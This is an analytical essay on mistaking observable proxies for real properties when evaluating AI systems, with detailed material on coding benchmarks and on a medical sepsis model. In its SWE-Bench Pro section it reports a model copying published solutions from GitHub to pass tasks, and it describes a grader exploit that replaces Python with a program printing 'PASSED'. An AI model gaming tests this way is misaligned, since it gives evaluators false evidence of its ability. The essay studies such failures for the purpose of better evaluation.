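# Mistaking Proxies for Properties in the Evaluation of AI Systems

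## What it means to take a proxy for a property

To take a proxy for a property is to treat an observable sign of something as if it were the thing itself. For example, a hotel wants satisfied guests but cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it asks them to rate their stay from one to five. A manager who sees an average of 4.6 and concludes that the guests are satisfied is usually making a reasonable inference. It holds only if the guests who answered resemble those who did not, answered candidly, and were in a position to judge. The manager makes a mistake when he no longer notices that he is making an inference and treats the rating as the satisfaction itself.

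People judge AI systems by things they can observe. A buyer looks at a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An operator looks at a monitoring dashboard, and a customer's lawyer looks at an audit certificate. They want to know whether the system is useful, whether it behaves well, and whether the company running it follows the rules. The property is what a decision is about, such as usefulness or safety, and the proxy is the observable thing people use to judge it. The proxy-for-property error is reasoning or acting as if the proxy were the property, without checking the link between them.

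A false pass is a case in which the proxy is satisfied but the property is absent. For example, a guest might give five stars out of politeness and never come back. A reference outcome is a more direct measure of the property, usually harder to obtain, that can be used to check the proxy. For the hotel, it might be the share of guests who return within two years.

The gap is especially wide in some services because clients cannot judge the most important part of what they receive. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) warns that a doctor whose performance review depends on patient ratings may put more time into bedside manner and less into difficult decisions that save lives. It recommends keeping the ratings and adding longer-term outcomes such as recovery rates, which serve as reference outcomes.

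### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model, because they can directly observe almost nothing they want to measure. They developed the concept of construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports reading a measurement as a measurement of the intended property. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced it to the literature in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which grew out of a committee's attempt to say what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

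Some tests don't need a concept of an underlying property. An employer who gives applicants a block-moving task only has to find out whether the scores predict job performance. A spelling test only needs a fair sample of words. Anxiety, intelligence and creativity are harder to test, because there is no single outcome or list of tasks that everyone accepts as defining them.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the consequences with an invented questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation.) Reporting that correlation needs no further justification, but claiming that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety does, because other explanations are possible. It might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat at bad marks. The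 investigator then finds correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt thinking and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations count against ambition. The support for anxiety comes from how well the whole pattern fits a theory of what anxious people do. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory's web of expected relations a nomological network.

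On this account validity is a matter of degree, and sometimes one can put bounds on it. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. Suppose the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity. That suggests, tentatively, that at least 36 per cent is relevant. Even with this respectable correlation, the relevant share could be anywhere from 36 to 84 per cent.

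Coaching pupils is a better way to check whether a test measures ability. The test was tracking ability if coaching improves both a pupil's score and their schoolwork, but it is a poor measure of ability if only the score goes up, however well it once correlated. Training a language model on problems that closely resemble a benchmark is the same kind of coaching.

A proxy can also turn out to be a better measure than the one people first checked it against. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first accepted the expansion of mercury as a sign of heat because it roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch and fitted other regularities, such as melting points, and the kinetic theory of gases eventually explained why it worked. People now trust the thermometer over touch because it passed decades of checks that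 it could have failed.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, object that benchmarks turn limited technical performance into public evidence of "reasoning" or "safety". Following Wallach and colleagues, they argue that a test maker should first choose one of the many meanings of a phrase like "mathematical ability" to suit a stated purpose, and only then build and validate the test. A software engineer who wants accurate sums and a cognitive scientist who wants to compare machines with people would choose differently, and one score will not necessarily serve both. Many developers skip this step. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite, more than half rested on a contested definition or on none. They infer that many benchmarks are largely useless, which goes further than the evidence. A benchmark whose makers never reported a validation may still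 track the property, but someone has to check.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden take a stricter view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not part of this definition. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But reading ability does not make feet grow, so shoe size is not a valid measure of it.

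Failures of the causal condition are easy to miss in practice. A forum post titled *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* describes website experiments meant to test what information users cared about, or whether a bigger, shinier button would attract more clicks. The click counts were accurate, but the differences between them came mostly from latency, the delay in the site's response, which nobody had considered.

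The requirement that the attribute exist also matters. A model might refuse every question about nerve agents and still delete a customer's files without asking. If "safety" names several loosely related traits, no single score can measure it, though separate scores might measure each trait. The two accounts work well together for someone deciding whether to rely on a test. Borsboom and colleagues state what has to be true, and Cronbach and Meehl describe the pattern of evidence needed to find out whether it is.

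### Gaming a measure and forgetting that it is one

Every proxy for a complex property is imperfect, but using one is not in itself a mistake. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an unsigned online essay, quotes an example from David Kilcullen, a counter-insurgency expert, on measuring progress in Afghanistan. Violence tends to be low both in districts the government controls and in districts the enemy controls. A low count of attacks therefore shows that someone controls a district, but not who. An officer who knows this can still make good use of the count alongside other information.

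Goodhart's law describes a different problem, which is that a measure becomes less reliable when people are under pressure to improve it. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Once pay or prestige depends on a number, people find ways to raise it without improving the property it is meant to measure. In 2014 a whistle-blower told a British parliamentary committee that London police were recording robberies as "theft snatch" to meet their targets. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Branford and Kraft cite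 his remark as an admission of manipulation.

The police officers who relabelled robberies knew what a robbery was and gamed the measure deliberately. The proxy-for-property error is made by whoever reads the number, and it can happen without any gaming. An officer who sees few attacks in a district and reports that the government is winning there may not have been deceived by anyone. Something similar can happen when a measure becomes standard. Branford and Kraft give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on an automatic scoring tool called Perspective to decide which model outputs are hateful or toxic. It has become the accepted standard despite known biases, so in practice "toxic" comes to mean whatever Perspective scores highly.

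The two problems often occur together, and each makes the other more likely. For example, a manager who has forgotten what a number stands for is more likely to make it a target. But the problems call for different responses. Keeping test questions secret makes gaming harder but doesn't help a reader who never asks what the test measures.

### The surrogation experiments

Accounting researchers have run several experiments to test whether people really forget what a measure stands for or merely follow their incentives. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) gave the name "surrogation" to the tendency to let a measure replace, in one's thinking, the thing it was meant to represent. The paper explains surrogation through what psychologists call attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. For example,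 they may answer "Did the number go up?" instead of "Are we carrying out our strategy?" Michael Harris and Bill Tayler later gave the example of a firm that wants to "delight the customer" and tracks its progress by survey. According to Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019), they argue that employees will come to think the strategy is to maximise survey scores.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments on managerial decisions. Surrogation was more common among managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than among those whose pay depended on several measures of the same goal. The researchers also checked whether participants pursued the measure only because they were paid to, whatever they believed about it. The tendency persisted when the incentive was removed, and also when maximising the measure would have cost participants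 money, which financial self-interest does not explain.

The reply is stronger against a smaller study. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online and asked each to play the general manager of a town's water treatment plant. A consultant had proposed nine ways of changing the chemicals, which traded water quality for savings but all kept quality within the acceptable range. Half the participants received a fixed sum and half received 20 per cent of whatever the plant saved. On the nine-point scale of options, the fixed-pay group chose 4.56 on average and the other group 6.98, a gap of about one standard deviation. Akinyele also told half of each group that the city council was rigid about savings and the other half that it was flexible, which made no significant difference.

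The gap between 4.56 and 6.98, which Akinyele attributes to surrogation, could at least as easily reflect self-interest. Participants paid a share of the savings earned more by accepting worse water, so someone who kept water quality in mind might still have taken the money. The experiment shows that tying pay to a measure shifts decisions towards that measure, but it cannot show that anyone forgot what the measure was for.

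*Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive Effort* offers better evidence on forgetting. It found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their compensation didn't depend on it. This is important for AI evaluation because most readers of a leaderboard have no bonus that depends on the scores. The study also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than not surrogating.

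The same literature has found some things that weaken the effect. One is paying people on several measures of a goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who helped select the strategy surrogated less. Surprisingly, deliberating about the strategy without selecting it did not help. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that letting people explain their decisions in writing as well as in numbers also weakened the effect.

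All of this evidence comes from short tasks, often with people who have never met the customers or run the plant. Evidence from working organisations is harder to interpret. Harris and Tayler's main case is the American bank Wells Fargo. Its goal of building long-term customer relationships turned into a count of products sold per customer, and staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The staff were under heavy pressure to meet sales quotas, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from confusing the count with the goal and how much came from fear.

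### Why correlation is not enough

A proxy can correlate with a property even if a change that improves the proxy would not improve the property. This matters because people usually defend a proxy by its correlation with the property, while a decision-maker usually cares about whether the change will improve the property. Suppose a change, such as a higher dose of a drug or more of some kind of training, has correlation *a* with the proxy, and the proxy has correlation *b* with the property. Even if *a* and *b* are both positive, the correlation between the change and the property can be zero or negative.

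To see why, split the change into two parts. One part moves with the proxy, and the remainder is everything about the change that the proxy does not register. Split the property in the same way, into a part that moves with the proxy and a remainder that the proxy misses. With all quantities scaled to the same spread, the correlation between the change and the property is

*ab* + *c* × √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)),

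where *c* is the correlation between the two remainders. Nothing in *a* or *b* fixes *c*, which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In the worst case *c* is −1, and the correlation falls to

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.7, which many fields would regard as strong correlations, the product *ab* is 0.42 and the square root of 0.64 × 0.51 is about 0.57. The correlation between the change and the property can therefore be as low as about −0.15, so a change that reliably raises a good proxy may go with a slight fall in the property. When *a* and *b* are both positive, the correlation between the change and the property must be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. Here the sum is 0.85. Two correlations of 0.7 give 0.98, which is just too low, while two of 0.8 give 1.28 and guarantee a correlation of at least 0.28.

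The bound gives the range of possible correlations but little information about which are likely. If the two remainders are unrelated, the correlation is 0.42 and the proxy gives the right sign. For the correlation to be negative in this example, *c* has to fall below about −0.74, which means that the effects of the change that the proxy misses strongly oppose what the property needs. With weak proxies, much less opposition is enough. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the correlation turns negative when *c* is just below −0.1. In practice, it therefore matters what the change does besides moving the proxy.

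Doctors learned this through serious harm to patients. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory value or physical sign that stands in for what patients care about, which is how they feel, how well they function and how long they live. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the lower chambers of the heart were more likely to die suddenly. They prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats, expecting this to reduce deaths.

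The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the expectation. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs and admitted to the main comparison only those whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. By the standard of the proxy, treatment had worked in all of these patients. The investigators then randomly assigned them to keep taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, or to take a matching placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

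| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the excess deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. In the terms of the formula, the drugs had a lethal effect on the heart that the count of extra beats did not reflect. Nobody had falsified an electrocardiogram, but some writers would still classify CAST under Goodhart's law because doctors were acting directly on the measure. Either way, patients were in danger because doctors had assumed that suppressing extra beats protected them before anyone had compared deaths with and without the drugs.

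Cholesterol, by contrast, proved to be a good proxy. Doctors prescribed simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for some years before anyone had shown that it saved lives. In 1994 the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study reported 182 deaths among 2,221 heart patients on the drug and 256 among 2,223 on placebo. Both prescriptions had rested on similar reasoning: a risk factor predicts death and a drug improves the risk factor, so the drug should prevent deaths. Researchers could distinguish the good proxy from the bad one only through trials that counted deaths. Medical statisticians therefore require more of a surrogate endpoint than correlation with the outcome. A treatment's effect on the surrogate must also predict its effect on the outcome, which they usually check by pooling randomised trials that measured both.

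### Four proxies for AI systems

People who judge AI systems rely especially on four kinds of proxy: scores, monitors, certificates and legal immunity. Only the first three come from somebody examining or recording something. Legal immunity determines who can sue whom, and people read it as a sign of safety because they assume lawmakers would protect only products that deserve it.

| Proxy | What it directly shows | Property people take it for |
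|---|---|---|
| Score | How a system did on a fixed set of tasks, under test conditions | Usefulness in real work |
| Monitor | Recorded signals of what a system did | Good behaviour, or control over the system |
| Certificate | A third party's statement that an organisation or product met stated criteria, within a stated scope and time | Compliance while the system operates |
| Immunity | A legal rule that blocks some claims against a developer | Safety |

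## Coding benchmarks: passing the tests and writing usable code

Benchmark scores have become a routine part of how companies choose AI models, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. The director wants usable code, meaning code that a project's maintainers would accept, but the score only measures how often the model's code passed a set of automatic tests.

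### How SWE-bench grades a change

The problems in SWE-bench, released in 2023, come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub, that a programmer later resolved. The programmer's fix came with tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the results.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model submits a change, the grading program runs two sets of tests. One set failed on the old code and should pass on any code that resolves the issue. The other set passed on the old code and should still pass if the change hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

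The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so a different but correct fix can fail them. Some issue descriptions could also be read in several ways, while the tests accepted only one. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with these flaws. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently, and kept 500. AI companies soon began quoting scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, when they announced new models.

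### Two audits and a retraction

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI picked problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent of the audited problems.

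One of the flawed problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for a diagram-drawing component to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect. The programmer who fixed it wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. A model could make the diagrams come out as requested and still fail, because the test file will not load if the model gives its function a different name.

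The engineers found tests that were too strict in this way in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous flaws.

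OpenAI also found signs of contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. The SWE-bench projects are public, and many developers train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was probably added in a particular version of Django, the software being fixed. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

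Contamination distorts scores most where the tests are too strict. A model that has seen the pylint fix can name its function `get_annotation`, while an equally capable model that hasn't can only guess the name. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

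Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, had built Pro as a harder successor. Pro's public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the fixes often span several files. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the switch gives a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. On the public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

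In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of Pro as well, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation of Pro, five months after making it. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company could use them to recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks.

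If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some of the broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if the fault makes the task too easy. The engineers named incomplete testing as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and a partial fix could pass these. In other cases a model may have guessed an unstated detail or seen the answer.

### Repairing the benchmark

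*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Most of the faults they addressed would make correct code fail.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Likely effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 247 | Correct code fails |
| Tests require something the description does not state | 141 | Correct code fails |
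| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct code fails |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Incomplete code passes |
| Description gives away the solution | 22 | Task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

The total of 480 tasks is about twice OpenAI's count, but it includes every task for which the team changed at least one file, even if they only narrowed the list of tests that the grading program runs. It therefore does not mean that two-thirds of the tasks were broken.

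The team also found ways to pass without solving the task. One leading model had copied the published solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and it passed only 237 of those after the team blocked GitHub. The old grading program ran on the same virtual machine the model had just used, so a script could get full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED", without touching the project's code. The new version cuts off internet access and grades each change on a clean copy of the project.

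Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the repaired tasks, or 99.4 per cent. This score doesn't establish near-perfect programming ability, because the fixes were public before the models finished training, and a model can recall any it memorised even without internet access. The repairs did show that faulty grading had hidden some of the models' ability. For example, no model had solved a task about listing Mac applications until the team specified in the description that the program should drop ".app" from the names. All five systems they then tried solved it.

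### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even a sound test only checks whether code works in the situations its author thought of. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, also care whether they can read the code and build on it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used maintainers' decisions as a reference outcome in a study published in March 2026.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their reasons. METR did not tell them which changes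 came from an AI.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR treated this as the best result one could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

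Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not resolve the issue, even though they passed every test. The second group are false passes even for someone who only wants working code.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may come from the projects' standards or from one person's strictness. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the 68 per cent too high and the gap too large.

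The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose change needs work normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions would prevent many of the rejections. The fixes were also small, and the human versions averaged about 17 lines. In METR's data, acceptance appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

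### Newer models

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved a great deal since. Two newer benchmarks give some idea of how current models would do, though neither has maintainers judge each change, as METR's study did.

Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel, assesses both whether code passes behavioural tests and how well it is written. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1 per cent of tasks, but met both the behavioural and quality standards on only 34.7 per cent. About 44 per cent of the solutions that passed the tests therefore fell short on quality. Two language models judged quality. Snorkel had checked that their verdicts agreed with those of human experts, but the verdicts are still a proxy for a maintainer's decision.

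Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, took a different approach with its benchmark FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and marking criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are conditions for accepting the code, and a change that misses any of them scores zero. To avoid the pylint problem, the graders can use a language model to adapt the tests to the names a solution uses.

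One FrontierCode task requires a single function for printing all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made this a reason to reject the change, and a test that compared the output would have missed it.

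Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 54.6 per cent on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 45.5 per cent on the harder version 2.0. These scores are far below the 99.4 per cent on the repaired Pro, but the difference does not measure the gap between working code and acceptable code. The tasks are different, Cognition chose them to be hard, and the scores are weighted marks, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the view that coding agents still have room to improve.

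A maintainer's acceptance doesn't guarantee that a change does what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes that were meant to make programs faster. Of 30 that maintainers had accepted, only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Rejection is also ambiguous. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7 per cent of rejected agent changes reflected a clear failure by the agent.

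### Why the errors run both ways

The same benchmark score can be too low for one purpose and too high for another. A score on Verified may underestimate how often a strong model writes working code. Flawed tests account for a larger share of a strong model's failures, because it solves most of the sound problems, while a weak model also fails many problems that it cannot solve. The problems with flawed tests therefore look like the hardest ones.

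OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems, which is 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them but never guessed or remembered an unstated requirement would score 83.6 per cent. The best models already scored 80.9 per cent, so progress on Verified could have slowed even if the models were improving quickly.

The same score overestimates how often a model writes code that a maintainer would accept, because the tests don't check most of what maintainers look for. The two errors don't cancel out. Correcting the pylint test would give some models credit they deserve, but it would not make their code easier to maintain.

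METR's study found less evidence of flawed tests than OpenAI's audit did, but the two examined different kinds of cases. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7 per cent) where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have flawed tests. METR's few cases came from a pilot and a later check, and its models included older ones that failed more often through their own mistakes.

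The percentages also measure different things. OpenAI's reviewers judged whether a problem was flawed, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected change deserved to pass. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is flawed, but it still correctly rejects a change that does not work. METR's 27 issues are too few for a precise estimate. Even if METR had chosen them at random, which it did not, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19 per cent.

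This matters for METR's main result because METR assumed maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. About 44 per cent of the models' attempts failed. If maintainers would have accepted 19 per cent of those, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. Flawed tests could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### How common the problem is

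SWE-bench is not unusually bad for a benchmark, though it has received more scrutiny than most. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite. Twenty-nine experts read the papers, which came from the proceedings of leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

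Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27 per cent took some of their questions from whatever material was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues explain the risk with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Because the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. One weakness of the review is that two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

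Newer benchmarks have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of Agents' Last Exam. The best agents score below one per cent on that benchmark's hardest tasks. In 27 of the 82 tasks, the grading program passed a wrong answer or failed a correct one, and the auditors confirmed each case by running an actual answer through it. One task requires agents to identify genes with higher or lower activity in a set of samples, but its grading program does not deduct marks for wrongly listed genes. The auditors found a lower rate of faults in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a defective result.

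Contamination also affects two earlier coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan in which models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent.

### Do rankings survive?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, knows these faults but still defends benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores mean little.

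The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it using the original method. The systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a tougher check called ImageNot. Researchers built a dataset of the same size from messy web images, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

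Coding benchmarks offer some support too. The eight models that Cognition compares scored 9 to 27 points lower on FrontierCode 2.0 than on version 1.1. The top two kept their places, and the order of the others changed little, except that SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth.

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a reliable ranking is enough for a research team that wants to know whether its new model is better than the old one. The engineering director in Ganhotra's example needs more than a ranking, because the top-ranked model may still write code that needs too much correction to be worth using.

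Benchmarks can even rank models in the wrong order. In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same images, but companies choose their own training data for language models, and some prepare for a benchmark more than others. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) found that language-model benchmarks disagree about which models are better, even when they are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agreed much better after the researchers gave every model the same training for each benchmark. These new rankings help show which model has the most potential, but the order may be different for a customer who buys a model without the extra training.

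Rankings also become unreliable when the best models solve nearly every task. On the repaired Pro, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1, a difference of two tasks out of 642. Dan and colleagues say gaps this small do not reflect a difference in capability.

The ranking of models can also change when people care about something the benchmark does not measure. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human would need) at which the model succeeds half the time. It made one estimate using the automatic tests to judge success and another using the maintainers' decisions.

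| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the automatic tests but joint last by the maintainers' decisions, which fits METR's observation that its code quality was well below the Anthropic models'. These estimates are rough because few of the tasks were very short or very long. On Senior SWE-Bench, which tested newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a clear lead on the behavioural tests but tied with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol when quality also counted.

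## Medical AI: validation results and results with patients

The engineering director in Ganhotra's example chooses a coding model from one figure on a slide. Hospitals have bought prediction software on similar evidence for years. They also keep detailed records of what happens to patients, so researchers can compare the advertised accuracy with results on the wards.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic patient records, released a model that estimates the risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches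 a threshold the hospital has set.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. But an AUC doesn't tell a ward how many alerts to expect, because it takes no account of the hospital's threshold or of how common sepsis is. With the threshold at 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the published totals give these counts:

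| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm detected one in three sepsis cases. It also went off in 17 per cent of the hospital stays without sepsis, and because those stays outnumbered the sepsis cases by 14 to 1, about seven in eight alerts were false.

Doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases, and only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model was meant to find patients whom doctors might otherwise miss. By that standard, the 183 are the relevant cases, and staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts to reach each of them.

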